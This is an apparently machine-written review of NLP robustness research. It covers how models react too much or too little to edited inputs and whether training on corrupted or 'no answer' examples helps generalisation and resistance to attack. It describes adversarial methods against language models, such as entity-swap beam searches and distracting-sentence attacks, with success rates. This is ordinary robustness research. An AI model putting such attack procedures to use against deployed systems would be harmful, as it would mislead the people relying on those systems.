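# Does training models to react to corrupted input improve out-of-distribution generalisation or adversarial robustness?

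## Two ways of failing: reacting too much and reacting too little

Language models that classify text or answer questions about it sometimes react more or less strongly to a changed input than a human reader would. A model may abandon a correct answer when a word is replaced with a near-synonym, yet keep its answer with almost no loss of confidence when the word is replaced with its opposite or the whole sentence is shuffled into nonsense. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) study both faults by corrupting inputs, which means changing them deliberately, whether or not the correct answer changes. Some also include corrupted inputs in training so that the model learns to react to them. Researchers disagree about whether this training also makes the model better on text from new sources and harder to attack, or replaces one weakness with another.

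### One sentence pair, three edits

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave annotators the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", which follows from it. A model should react differently to each of three edits to this pair.

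| Edit | Edited sentence | Correct label | What a good model does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym swap | There are animals outside | Entailment | Keeps its answer |
| Antonym swap | There are animals indoors | Contradiction | Switches to contradiction |
| Full shuffle | field are through two running a dogs | None | Withdraws its answer, or guesses with low confidence |

The synonym swap preserves the label and the antonym swap changes it. "Contradiction" is the right label for the antonym swap only because the task assumes by convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Otherwise, dogs in a field do not rule out a cat in a kitchen. Bowman and colleagues removed this ambiguity by having annotators write every hypothesis about the same photograph as its premise. They point out that without such a rule, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking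 in the Atlantic could contradict each other or describe two unrelated accidents.

The shuffle is a label-destroying corruption, which Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) define in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* as a change that leaves the true label undefined. They argue that even "neutral" is wrong, because that label is for a sentence unrelated to the premise, and a shuffled hypothesis is not a sentence. A reliable model forced to pick a label should match its original answer only as often as expected by chance, and its confidence should be near 1/N for N labels, or about 33% in NLI. Crowd workers judged 94% of the paper's shuffled sentences incomprehensible, against 8% of untouched ones. This standard is strict, since a person forced to guess the label of the shuffled pair in the table would probably choose entailment because the dogs and the field are both still there. Fine-tuned models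 fall far short of the standard, keeping most of their original answers.

### The two faults defined

Here, f is the model, x is an input that f answers correctly, and x' is the edited version of x. The oracle O returns the true label of any input.

- Oversensitivity: f(x') ≠ f(x) while O(x') = O(x). The answer changes and the truth does not.
- Undersensitivity: f(x') = f(x) while O(x') ≠ O(x), or while O(x') is undefined. The truth changes or disappears and the answer stays.

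These two failures have several names in the literature. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses an oracle to define perturbation-based and invariance-based adversarial examples for image classifiers. Invariance means that the output stays the same when the input changes. Other names for undersensitivity are overstability, obstinacy and excessive invariance.

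Not everyone accepts the clause about undefined labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) lets its oracle return a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label, but excludes that class from its definition of an invariance failure. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) calls it unclear how a model should behave on unnatural text, and uses well-formed questions where possible. The disagreement matters for training. An antonym swap makes the old answer false, so the model has to learn a new one. After a shuffle, keeping the old answer is a mistake only if the model ought to signal that there is nothing to answer, in which case it has to learn a kind of refusal.

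Undersensitivity and oversensitivity are both defined by comparing two inputs, and Jacobsen and colleagues show that the same wrong answer can count as either, depending on which input it is compared with. Suppose a model predicts that the dogs-in-a-field premise entails "There are animals indoors". Compared with "There are animals outdoors", which the model correctly labelled as entailment, the error is undersensitivity, because the correct label changed but the model's answer did not. Compared with "There are animals inside", which the model correctly labelled as a contradiction, the error is oversensitivity, because replacing a word with its synonym changed the model's answer.

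The distracting sentences in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) are a similarly awkward case. Jia and Liang added a sentence to a paragraph that resembled the question without answering it, and models switched their answer to a name in the added sentence. This is oversensitivity by the definitions above, because the correct answer didn't change. Jia and Liang class it as overstability, because the model treats a sentence that merely shares words with the question as if it answered the question.

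A model can react both too much and too little to changes in the same input. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give an example from BERT, a pre-trained language model Google released in 2018. The premise is about employers who are still driving, and the hypothesis is that they "have continued to operate motor vehicles". BERT judged with 99.3% confidence that the premise entailed the hypothesis. Synonym swaps that turned "continued" into "incessant" and one "employers" into "employer" changed its answer to neutral, with 94.7% confidence. Changing "employers" to "employee" in the hypothesis left the answer as entailment, with 99.5% confidence, although the premise gives no information about employees. On a pair of duplicate questions about the difference between analog and digital systems, changing "difference" to "sameness" raised the model's confidence that the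 two were duplicates from 92.2% to 97.6%.

"Have incessant to operate" is hardly English, and a sceptic could say that this edit destroyed the label. Any such experiment has this problem, because no experimenter has O. Experimenters use word lists instead, which err in both directions. Chen and colleagues note that changing the human "race" to the human "competition" changes the meaning, though a thesaurus permits it. Conversely, an antonym can leave the label unchanged. "The weather is bad, we should go out and have fun" still entails a wish for outdoor activities, as it did with "great" instead of "bad". Chen and colleagues therefore ran antonym attacks only where the label was likely to flip, leaving out neutral NLI pairs. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites an examination of several standard text attacks, which found that a significant portion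 of the supposedly label-preserving edits did not preserve the label. Published figures therefore count some correct predictions as oversensitivity or undersensitivity, because the edits did not affect the label as intended.

Newer models still show both faults. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 loses about as much accuracy as open-weight models when word-level changes disturb the prompt. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) reversed a key word in programming problems, for example changing "max" to "min". A program that solves the changed problem should fail the original problem's tests, but only 54% of the programs from six leading models of mid-2025 did. That figure probably overstates how often the models responded to the change, since a program that is broken for some other reason also fails those tests.

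### New data and attacks

"More robust" can mean two things, and a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the other.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is performance on data from a different source, genre or selection process than the training data. The test set is fixed, and the score is accuracy or an equivalent. Adversarial robustness is performance against an attacker who starts from inputs that a particular model gets right and searches for edits that make that model fail. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of those inputs for which the attacker finds such an edit. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats both as forms of distribution shift, but also collects cases in which a method that helped on one form hurt on another. Wang and colleagues call transfer between natural and synthetic shifts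 relatively underexplored, and cite work on images in which robustness to synthetic changes helped little or not at all on naturally different data.

OOD tests vary a lot in severity, as the main NLI datasets show. SNLI (Bowman and colleagues) has 570,152 pairs whose premises are photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which was built to be broader and has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. Only five of these genres appear in its training data. The "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

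MNLI's mismatched set is the most convenient OOD test and one of the easiest. The best model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on matched data and 72.1% on mismatched. It scored 60.7% on SNLI's captions, while the same architecture trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. These models predate BERT, and the gaps will differ for later ones, but a claim of better OOD generalisation that rests on the mismatched set alone deserves some suspicion.

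Challenge sets are harsher because their makers target shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in a dataset but aren't the reason for it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models choose entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Their test set, HANS, contains many pairs for which that rule fails, like "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Models trained on MNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on it. ANLI, the dataset from *Adversarial NLI* (2019), is partly an attack and partly a fixed test. People wrote hypotheses to fool a current model over three rounds of increasing difficulty, and after each round the team trained a new model and set aside a new test set.

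QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora, and the task is to decide whether they are duplicates. SQuAD has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of the paragraph. Its successor, SQuAD2.0, adds over 43,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer, for which the right output is "no answer". A model can therefore abstain correctly on SQuAD2.0, an option missing from the standard label sets of NLI and QQP.

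*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) divides its attacks into Should-Not-Change edits, such as paraphrases and grammar slips, and Should-Change edits, such as turning "install" into "uninstall" or "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee". Most researchers run only Should-Not-Change attacks. Li and colleagues say that adversarial examples are typically assumed to preserve the label, and both Welbl and colleagues and Chen and colleagues note that earlier NLP work focused on oversensitivity.

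A model can look adversarially robust because it reacts too little to changes in its input. If a model answers "entailment" to everything, a synonym attack on the pairs it gets right would have a success rate of 0%, which looks like perfect robustness. But an antonym attack that changes the correct label would succeed every time, because the model would still answer "entailment".

### Two predictions

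Researchers have tried to correct both faults through training. Sensitivity training teaches a model to change its answer, withdraw it or lower its confidence when an edit changes the correct label or leaves the input without one. Invariance training teaches it to keep its answer when an edit preserves the label. Either becomes adversarial training when researchers search for edits that make the model fail and train on those. There are two opposing lines of thought about the side effects.

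One argument for this training is that undersensitivity comes from shortcuts. If a model decides by a single cue, such as a negation word in the hypothesis, edits elsewhere in the input won't change its answer, even when they change the meaning. The same model fails on new data in which the cue no longer goes with the label, and an attacker can fool it by disturbing the cue while preserving the meaning. Since all three failures share a cause, the argument goes, fixing undersensitivity should also improve generalisation and adversarial robustness. Welbl and colleagues similarly argue that a model which reacts where it should will also rely less on shallow cues. Jacobsen and colleagues trace excessive invariance to "narrow learning", in which a classifier uses only a few highly predictive features.

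There is good recent evidence for the first step of this argument, that shortcuts make models insensitive to corrupted input. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from NLI items. Systems that answer without reasoning first kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose collection method leaves less room for cues. To rule out memorised test items, the researchers built 368 new ones from recent Wikipedia text, mostly with hypotheses written by two other language models, and kept only items whose labels human volunteers had confirmed. With the nouns deleted, all eight large language models tested held up better on items in MNLI's style than on items without its best-known cues. Deleting the function words that carry those cues, rather than the nouns, reversed the advantage.

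The next step in the argument, that teaching a model to react to corruption makes it give up the shortcut, is weaker. The model could instead learn to recognise the corruption, such as broken word order, and keep using the shortcut on every well-formed sentence. This is harder with antonym swaps than with shuffles, because the swapped sentences still read as ordinary text.

The opposing prediction is that sensitivity and invariance trade off, so correcting one failure worsens the other. Tramèr and colleagues derive this for images. Training a model to give the same output for every input within some distance of x also trains it to give that output for inputs in that range whose true label differs. They call this mismatch distance-oracle misalignment. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to text, treating a word's close neighbours in GloVe as synonyms. GloVe is a set of word vectors in which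 words with similar uses lie near each other, but these words can differ in meaning. Jia and Liang had earlier used the nearest GloVe neighbours of names and numbers to change the meaning of questions, for example by replacing "ABC" with "NBC".

This argument supports only the claim that invariance training leads to undersensitivity. The converse claim, that sensitivity training leads to oversensitivity, needs its own mechanism. For example, a model might learn to treat any odd word as a sign that the answer should flip. The definitions don't force a trade-off, since a model identical to O would have neither fault. When the trade-off appears, it comes from training edits that track the true label poorly, or from training on one kind of edit without the other.

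The two predictions differ most over synonym attacks on a model that has had sensitivity training. The attack success rate should fall if shortcuts cause both faults, but rise if reducing either fault worsens the other. If shortcuts are the cause, performance on OOD data should also improve, most on challenge sets like HANS and perhaps too little to detect on MNLI's mismatched genres. The trade-off account gives no clear prediction for OOD data, except where the correct answers depend on small differences that the training taught the model to ignore.

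## Question answering and dialogue models trained to notice changed meaning

One of the first experiments with sensitivity training used dialogue, where a model writes a whole reply instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. Niu and Bansal worked mainly with the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a million two-person technical-support conversations from chat logs. They compared the model's next reply in each conversation with the human reply using F1, which combines how much of the human reply's content the model produced with how much of the model's content was in the human reply. They calculated one F1 for technical verbs such as "install" (activities) and another for technical nouns such as "root" (entities). Scores on this task are very low. Their two models, VHRED and Reranking-RL, reached activity F1s of 5.94 and 5.67 out of 100, so the differences below are fractions of a point.

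For the Should-Not-Change edits, Niu and Bansal swapped neighbouring words, dropped very common words, paraphrased phrases or whole utterances, and added grammar errors. For the Should-Change edits, they negated the first verb of each utterance, or replaced the first verb, adjective or adverb that had an antonym with that antonym. Neither Should-Change edit significantly changed either model's score against the original reference reply. The score should have fallen, since a good reply to "suggest you reinstall grub" is unlikely to suit "suggest you don't reinstall grub".

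### Making the old reply less likely

Training on the Should-Not-Change edits is simple: pair the edited conversation with the original reply and train as usual. The Should-Change edits have no such target, because nobody has written the right reply to the negated conversation. Niu and Bansal therefore used a max-margin loss, which treats the edited conversation and the old reply as a negative example. For an original conversation s, its altered version a and a reply t, the loss is

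max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s)),

with the margin M set to 0.1. The loss is zero once the reply is about 10.5% more probable after the original conversation than after the altered one, and positive otherwise. They added it, with equal weight, to the ordinary training loss on unedited conversations. A well-trained model already satisfies the margin for the human-written replies, so when they started from such a model they used its own most likely reply as t. That reply changes as training goes on, which keeps supplying new negative examples.

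The table gives activity F1 and entity F1. Higher is better on original input, but lower is better on edited input because the old reply no longer fits.

| Test input | VHRED before | VHRED after | Reranking-RL before | Reranking-RL after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negated | 6.06 / 3.42 | 5.01 / 3.12 | 5.61 / 3.79 | 4.92 / 2.78 |
| Original, after negation training | 5.94 / 3.52 | 6.07 / 3.46 | 5.67 / 3.73 | 6.10 / 3.93 |
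| Antonyms | 5.85 / 3.56 | 5.43 / 3.43 | 5.68 / 3.70 | 5.30 / 2.95 |
| Original, after antonym training | 5.94 / 3.52 | 5.98 / 3.56 | 5.67 / 3.73 | 5.80 / 3.71 |

Negation training and antonym training both made the models react to the edits. On original conversations, neither significantly improved VHRED. Negation training significantly improved both of Reranking-RL's scores, while antonym training significantly improved only its activity score. Should-Not-Change training helped more. Training on all five edits together raised VHRED's scores to 6.74 and 3.97 on original input, and training on word swaps alone raised Reranking-RL's to 6.36 and 4.39. The best VHRED model in the paper, which set a new record on the task, therefore had no Should-Change training.

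Human judges compared VHRED's replies on 100 conversations before and after each kind of training. They preferred the negation-trained model 34 times and the original 41 times. They preferred the antonym-trained model 40 times and the original 31 times. With so few comparisons, neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The judges also preferred the model trained on all the Should-Not-Change edits to the original by 49 to 28, which probably is distinguishable from chance.

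Niu and Bansal also tested whether the max-margin loss would have helped Reranking-RL regardless of which negative examples it used. They replaced the altered conversations with random ones from the corpus and found no significant change in either model. This suggests that the close resemblance between the original and altered conversations matters, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A reply is often already less probable after an unrelated conversation, in which case the loss is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

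A lower score on altered input also doesn't mean the new reply is good. After negation training, VHRED answered the conversation about not reinstalling grub by writing "I don't know how to do that" twice in one sentence. It had stopped giving its old reply, but the loss didn't train it to give a better one.

Their second task shows a limit of the method. Two bots each hold a private list of entries and exchange messages and guesses to find the one entry they share. The bots finished the task 94% of the time with normal messages and 95% of the time when every word except the names of entities was random. Replacing the entities with misleading ones reduced the completion rate to 77%. Niu and Bansal decided against training on the misleading entities, because a bot cannot tell from a message whether its partner's entity is genuine. It would have learned to disregard entities that also appear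 in its own list, which it needs to find the shared entry.

The dialogue experiments mostly do not test the two predictions about side effects. Niu and Bansal tested each model on the edit it was trained on and on the original test set. They do not report whether negation training made the models more or less sensitive to paraphrases, and the original test conversations all came from the same corpus as the training data.

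### Searching for changes a model fails to notice

In reading comprehension, models can be trained to respond to an altered question with the "no answer" output of SQuAD2.0. To build that dataset, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had crowd workers write unanswerable questions that looked answerable. The researchers checked 100 of these questions and found that 93 had no answer in the paragraph. Their models estimate the probability that a question is unanswerable and abstain when it passes a threshold tuned on development data.

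Welbl and colleagues attacked a large BERT model already trained on SQuAD2.0, including its tens of thousands of unanswerable questions.

1. Take a question that the model answers, and record the answer and its probability.
2. Swap a named entity for another of the same type, such as one place for another, or swap a word for another with the same part of speech. The replacements come from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the training set, which supplied on average 5,126 entities per type and 2,337 words per part of speech.
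3. Run the model on the altered questions. If one of them gives the original answer a higher probability than the original question did, stop and count a success.
4. Otherwise keep the five most promising alterations and swap something else in each of them, up to a fixed number of rounds. This is a beam search with a width of five.

The search budget depends on the number of rounds and how many random replacements the attacker tries at each step. With six rounds and 256 replacements per step, the search runs the model at most 7,680 times per question.

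In one example, a paragraph reports that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the question named Robert Oppenheimer instead of Fort Caroline, BERT gave the same answer with 99% probability.

Part-of-speech swaps succeeded on more than 60% of questions with a single round and 32 replacements, and on 95% with a large budget. Entity swaps succeeded on 54.7% with 256 replacements. This test is stricter than the definition of undersensitivity because it requires the probability to rise.

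On the other hand, some of the successes aren't failures by the model. Welbl and colleagues inspected samples of 100 successful attacks and sorted the altered questions by hand:

| Altered question | Part-of-speech swaps | Entity swaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid: unanswerable, or needs a different answer | 51% | 84% |
| Still has the same answer | 15% | 5% |
| Semantically incoherent | 24% | 5% |
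| Syntax error | 10% | 6% |

Replacing "annual" with "every year" in "What were the annual carriage fees for the channels?" doesn't change the answer, so the model was right to keep it. If the 51% holds at the largest budget, part-of-speech swaps found valid attacks on roughly half of the questions, and entity swaps found them on about 46% (84% of 54.7%). The gap between the two headline rates therefore comes mostly from invalid alterations. The true share of vulnerable questions could be higher than either figure, because the search stops at the first success and may miss a valid alteration it would have found later.

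The model had been less confident about the questions that proved vulnerable to entity swaps (72.9% on average, against 83.8% for the rest). RoBERTa, a better version of BERT with longer pre-training on more text, was less vulnerable than BERT. It was vulnerable on 34.5% of questions, and BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of those.

Training on the human-written unanswerable questions in SQuAD2.0 already seems to have helped. With one round and 32 replacements, entity-swap attacks succeeded on 34% of questions for the SQuAD2.0 model, compared with 70% for a model trained on the older SQuAD1.1, where every question has an answer. But the SQuAD1.1 model couldn't abstain, so it isn't clear what it should have done with an unanswerable question.

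### Training on "no answer"

Welbl and colleagues tried two defences that add altered questions to training with "no answer" as the target. In data augmentation, they swapped entities at random. In adversarial training, they used a short version of the search to find swaps that fooled the current model, and repeated the search as the model changed. For SQuAD2.0, both defences gave the loss on altered questions a quarter of the weight of the loss on ordinary ones. They used only entity swaps because part-of-speech swaps produced too many questions for which "no answer" might be the wrong target.

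They also ran the experiment with a smaller BERT model on NewsQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about CNN articles. F1 here measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers. The attacks in the table used 256 replacements per step.

| Dataset and training | Attack success | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD2.0, standard | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
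| SQuAD2.0, data augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD2.0, adversarial training | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| NewsQA, standard | 37.3% | 53.1 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| NewsQA, data augmentation | 20.8% | 53.6 | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| NewsQA, adversarial training | 29.1% | 50.4 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

Training on random swaps protected the models better than adversarial training, which used swaps found by search, and the random swaps took less computation to produce. Welbl and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have overfitted to the particular swaps the search found.

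The protection also extended to entities that had not appeared in the training swaps. On a separate set of replacements, attack success on SQuAD2.0 was 51.7% with standard training, 20.7% with data augmentation and 23.8% with adversarial training. These replacements were still entity swaps. The paper reports no results for part-of-speech attacks on the defended models, so it is unknown whether training on entity swaps also protects against changed verbs.

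On SQuAD2.0, data augmentation lowered F1 by 4.9 points on answerable questions and raised it by 4.7 on unanswerable ones. Overall F1 barely changed because the evaluation set contains about as many of each. The augmented model would be worse for a user who mostly asks answerable questions. Mislabelled training data probably contributed to the drop, since any random swap that leaves the answer unchanged trains the model to withhold a correct answer.

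A general reluctance to answer can explain only a small part of the drop in attack success. A model that abstained more often would resist this attack, just as a model that always gives the same answer resists synonym swaps, but it would also score worse on answerable questions. On SQuAD2.0, attack success fell by 36 points while F1 on answerable questions fell by five, and on NewsQA, data augmentation reduced attack success with no loss on answerable questions.

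### Distracting sentences

Welbl and colleagues tested whether their defence against altered questions also works against a different attack. They used AddSent and AddOneSent, two versions of Jia and Liang's distracting-sentence attack.

AddSent first replaces words in the question with antonyms and GloVe neighbours, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television. It then takes a fake answer of the right type, here "Central Park", from a table of 26 answer types, and uses about 50 hand-written rules to combine the altered question and fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar, producing up to five versions, and other workers remove any that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer. AddSent runs the model on every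 remaining version and keeps the most damaging one, while AddOneSent picks a version at random without running the model.

AddSent reduced the average F1 of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 on AddOneSent. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison for people because AddSent counts the worst of several attempts, so ordinary mistakes lower the human score.

Jia and Liang trained a model on automatically generated distractor sentences, which raised its score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4 F1. Most of this gain disappeared when they put the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and used different fake answers. The model then scored 39.2, against 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

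Welbl and colleagues' extra training data contained no distractors, so their model could not have learned this trick. Data augmentation with entity swaps raised its F1 from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent. Exact match, the share of answers that match a correct answer word for word, rose by 2.7 points on AddSent but only 0.1 on AddOneSent. The gains are modest, but they are evidence of transfer, because all the questions remain answerable and abstaining would have lowered the score.

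The transfer is also fairly narrow, because AddSent exploits undersensitivity and entity-swap training teaches almost the same distinction. The training teaches a model to reject a question about NBC when the paragraph discusses ABC, and AddSent just puts the altered name in the paragraph instead of the question. When Jia and Liang examined 100 failures of one model, 75 of the distractors contained a changed entity name. AddSent failures formally count as oversensitivity, so the transfer does contradict the claim that sensitivity training always makes oversensitivity worse. But it provides little evidence about synonyms, where a model has to recognise that two different words mean the same thing.

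### When abstaining hides an improvement

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested the human-written unanswerable questions in the same way in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a BERT variant designed to represent stretches of text) on either SQuAD1.1 or SQuAD2.0, and added distracting sentences much like AddOneSent's to answerable questions.

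RoBERTa scored 58.0 F1 under attack after training on SQuAD2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, compared with 70.5 after training on SQuAD1.1. It also scored lower without an attack, at 84.8 against 91.5. But the attack led the SQuAD2.0 model to give fewer wrong answers. It switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 8.0% of the questions, compared with 24.5% for the SQuAD1.1 model. On another 20.5%, it switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable".

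Tran and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and took each model's best actual answer:

| Model | SQuAD1.1 training, attacked | SQuAD2.0 training, attacked | SQuAD2.0 training, attacked, forced to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

When forced to answer, the SQuAD2.0 models scored 4.6 to 7.2 points higher than their SQuAD1.1 counterparts under attack, and about the same without an attack. Training on unanswerable questions therefore had two separable effects. The models became better at ranking the true answer above the distractor, as the shortcut argument predicts, but they also withdrew the answer too readily when something in the paragraph looked suspicious, which is a form of oversensitivity. Forcing an answer keeps the first effect and removes the second, but it requires knowing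 in advance that the question has an answer. In ordinary use nobody knows that, which is why the models were trained to abstain.

This also helps reconcile the result with Welbl and colleagues' gains on AddSent. Both models they compared had trained on SQuAD2.0 and could abstain, so the baseline already had this disadvantage, whereas Tran and colleagues compared models that could abstain with models that could not.

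The models may have learned new shortcuts for deciding when to abstain. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, negated test questions and counted how often models kept their original answers. A model trained on SQuAD2.0 did so less than 3% of the time, while models trained on other datasets did so 48% to 94% of the time. A model could score just as well by learning to abstain whenever it sees a negative, because 85% of the SQuAD2.0 training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable.

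Tran and colleagues attacked this kind of weakness by adding a sentence that closely resembled the question but had "not" before an adjective. The correct answer remained elsewhere in the paragraph. F1 fell by 57 to 61 points for the three SQuAD2.0 models, which changed a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of questions. They argue that the models find the sentence most similar to the question and decide whether to abstain mainly from that sentence. They report no results for SQuAD1.1 models on this attack, so part of the drop may come from the distraction alone. However, SQuAD1.1 models cannot abstain, so they could not make the most common error, which was wrongly answering "unanswerable".

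### Paragraphs with only one possible answer

Welbl and colleagues report the 10.9-point gain with a deliberately biased training set taken from earlier work by Lewis and Fan. It contains only SQuAD1.1 questions that ask for a person, a date or a number and whose paragraph mentions a single expression of that type. The test questions ask for the same types of answer, but their paragraphs contain several candidates.

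Suppose a training paragraph says that a school called Northfield had 300 pupils and contains no other numbers, and the question is "How many pupils did Northfield have?" A model can answer correctly by reading "How many" and copying the only number, without reading "Northfield". A model that does this will fail on a test paragraph that also gives another school's enrolment. Data augmentation adds questions such as "How many pupils did Eastbrook have?" for the same training paragraph, with "no answer" as the target. Copying the only number is wrong for these questions, and the school's name distinguishes them from the questions the paragraph does answer.

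The trained models improved on the test set. The last column comes from a control in which Welbl and colleagues combined the training and test data and split them again, so that both sets had the same mix of paragraphs.

| Question type | F1, biased training | F1, with data augmentation | F1, no mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

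Augmentation recovered between a quarter and a third of the F1 lost to the bias. This is the clearest support in question answering for the idea that a model trained to react to changed meaning also stops relying on a shortcut. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers knew which shortcut the data encouraged, and entity swaps happen to penalise exactly that one.

The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. Welbl and colleagues set aside 40% of the biased-data test set for development, so they tuned their models on data with the same shift as the final test. When they used the original split, with no separate development set, the gain was 10.0 points for numbers, 2.4 for dates and 0.3 for people. Only the gain for numbers is large in both set-ups.

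### New domains and paraphrases

The paragraphs selected by the number of candidate answers all come from SQuAD, so they don't test generalisation to another dataset. Welbl and colleagues trained and tested separate models on SQuAD2.0 and NewsQA, but they don't report how a model trained on one dataset performed on the other, with or without the defence.

Tran and colleagues compared models trained on SQuAD1.1 with models trained on SQuAD2.0, which adds human-written unanswerable questions. They tested both on five other datasets, which include trivia questions, quiz-show clues, news articles and real search queries, and forced the SQuAD2.0 models to answer. Without an attack, average F1 was 54.5 for the SQuAD1.1 models and 53.7 for the SQuAD2.0 models. RoBERTa gained two points from the unanswerable questions, while BERT and SpanBERT lost 1.4 and 2.9. With distracting sentences added, average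 F1 was 39.3 for the SQuAD1.1 models and 42.3 for the SQuAD2.0 models, and all three models did better after SQuAD2.0 training. Training on unanswerable questions therefore made the models more resistant to distractors in new domains, but only when they were prevented from abstaining. It did not generally improve their performance in those domains without distractors.

In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, Maharana and Bansal (2020) trained RoBERTa on examples altered by a mixture of edits. These included distracting sentences, paraphrases and InvalidateAnswer, which deletes the sentence containing the answer, inserts a distractor and sets the target to "no answer". An automatic search, BayesAugment, chose how often to use each edit, guided by the model's score on a development set from the domain of interest.

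The resulting mixture raised the test F1 of models trained on SQuAD2.0 on two new domains, from 44.95 to 48.95 on NewsQA and from 36.01 to 40.99 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with web text. The search gave InvalidateAnswer, the "no answer" edit, a probability of 1.0 when the gowas a better score on SQuAD itself, but only 0.26 when the goal was TriviaQA and 0.0 when it was NewsQA. These are single outcomes of a noisy search over a dozen probabilities, so they don't prove that the edit hurts on new domains. But they suggest that the gains there came mainly from the other edits, which still require the model to find an answer.

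Altered questions may help more when they come with a real new answer. In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021) took questions typed into a search engine, retrieved passages that almost answered them, and had a language model write the question that each passage answered. A question about the captain of Richmond Football Club might lead to one about the captain of its reserve team, with that person's name as the target answer. Adding 90,000 such examples to 90,000 originals raised exact match from 35.90 to 42.89 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, from 50.57 to 53.36 on HotpotQA, and from 13.67 to 15.39 on TriviaQA. Exact match fell slightly on SQuAD and on the original data.

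More data alone doesn't explain this, since training on the same number of generated questions about randomly chosen passages reduced the BioASQ score to 32.58. The models also became more consistent on pairs of similar questions with different answers. On AmbigQA, which contains more precise versions of ambiguous questions, models that answered the first question correctly also answered the second correctly 55.93% of the time, up from 51.72%. The comparison with "no answer" training is only suggestive, because Paranjape and colleagues changed the passage as well as the question, which exposed their model to more varied text.

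Paraphrase attacks test more directly whether sensitivity training causes oversensitivity, but these papers don't provide the evidence needed to tell. Niu and Bansal had paraphrased conversations and negation-trained models but report no results for those models on those conversations. Welbl and colleagues and Tran and colleagues don't report attacking their models with reworded questions. Maharana and Bansal do, and training on an equal mixture of all their edits raised F1 on paraphrased SQuAD questions from 43.67 to 60.91. That mixture included paraphrased questions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training on "no answer".

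Maharana and Bansal found a trade-off in the opposite direction. They trained one model to keep its answer despite distracting sentences, and used no other kind of edit in training. Its F1 on paraphrased questions rose slightly, from 43.67 to 45.23, but its F1 on paragraphs with the answer deleted fell from 77.75 to 70.91.

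## Teaching models to reject scrambled text

NLI models have no equivalent of SQuAD2.0's "no answer", so researchers have to give them a way to withhold an answer, such as low confidence or an extra label, before training them to react to scrambled text.

### How many answers survive scrambling

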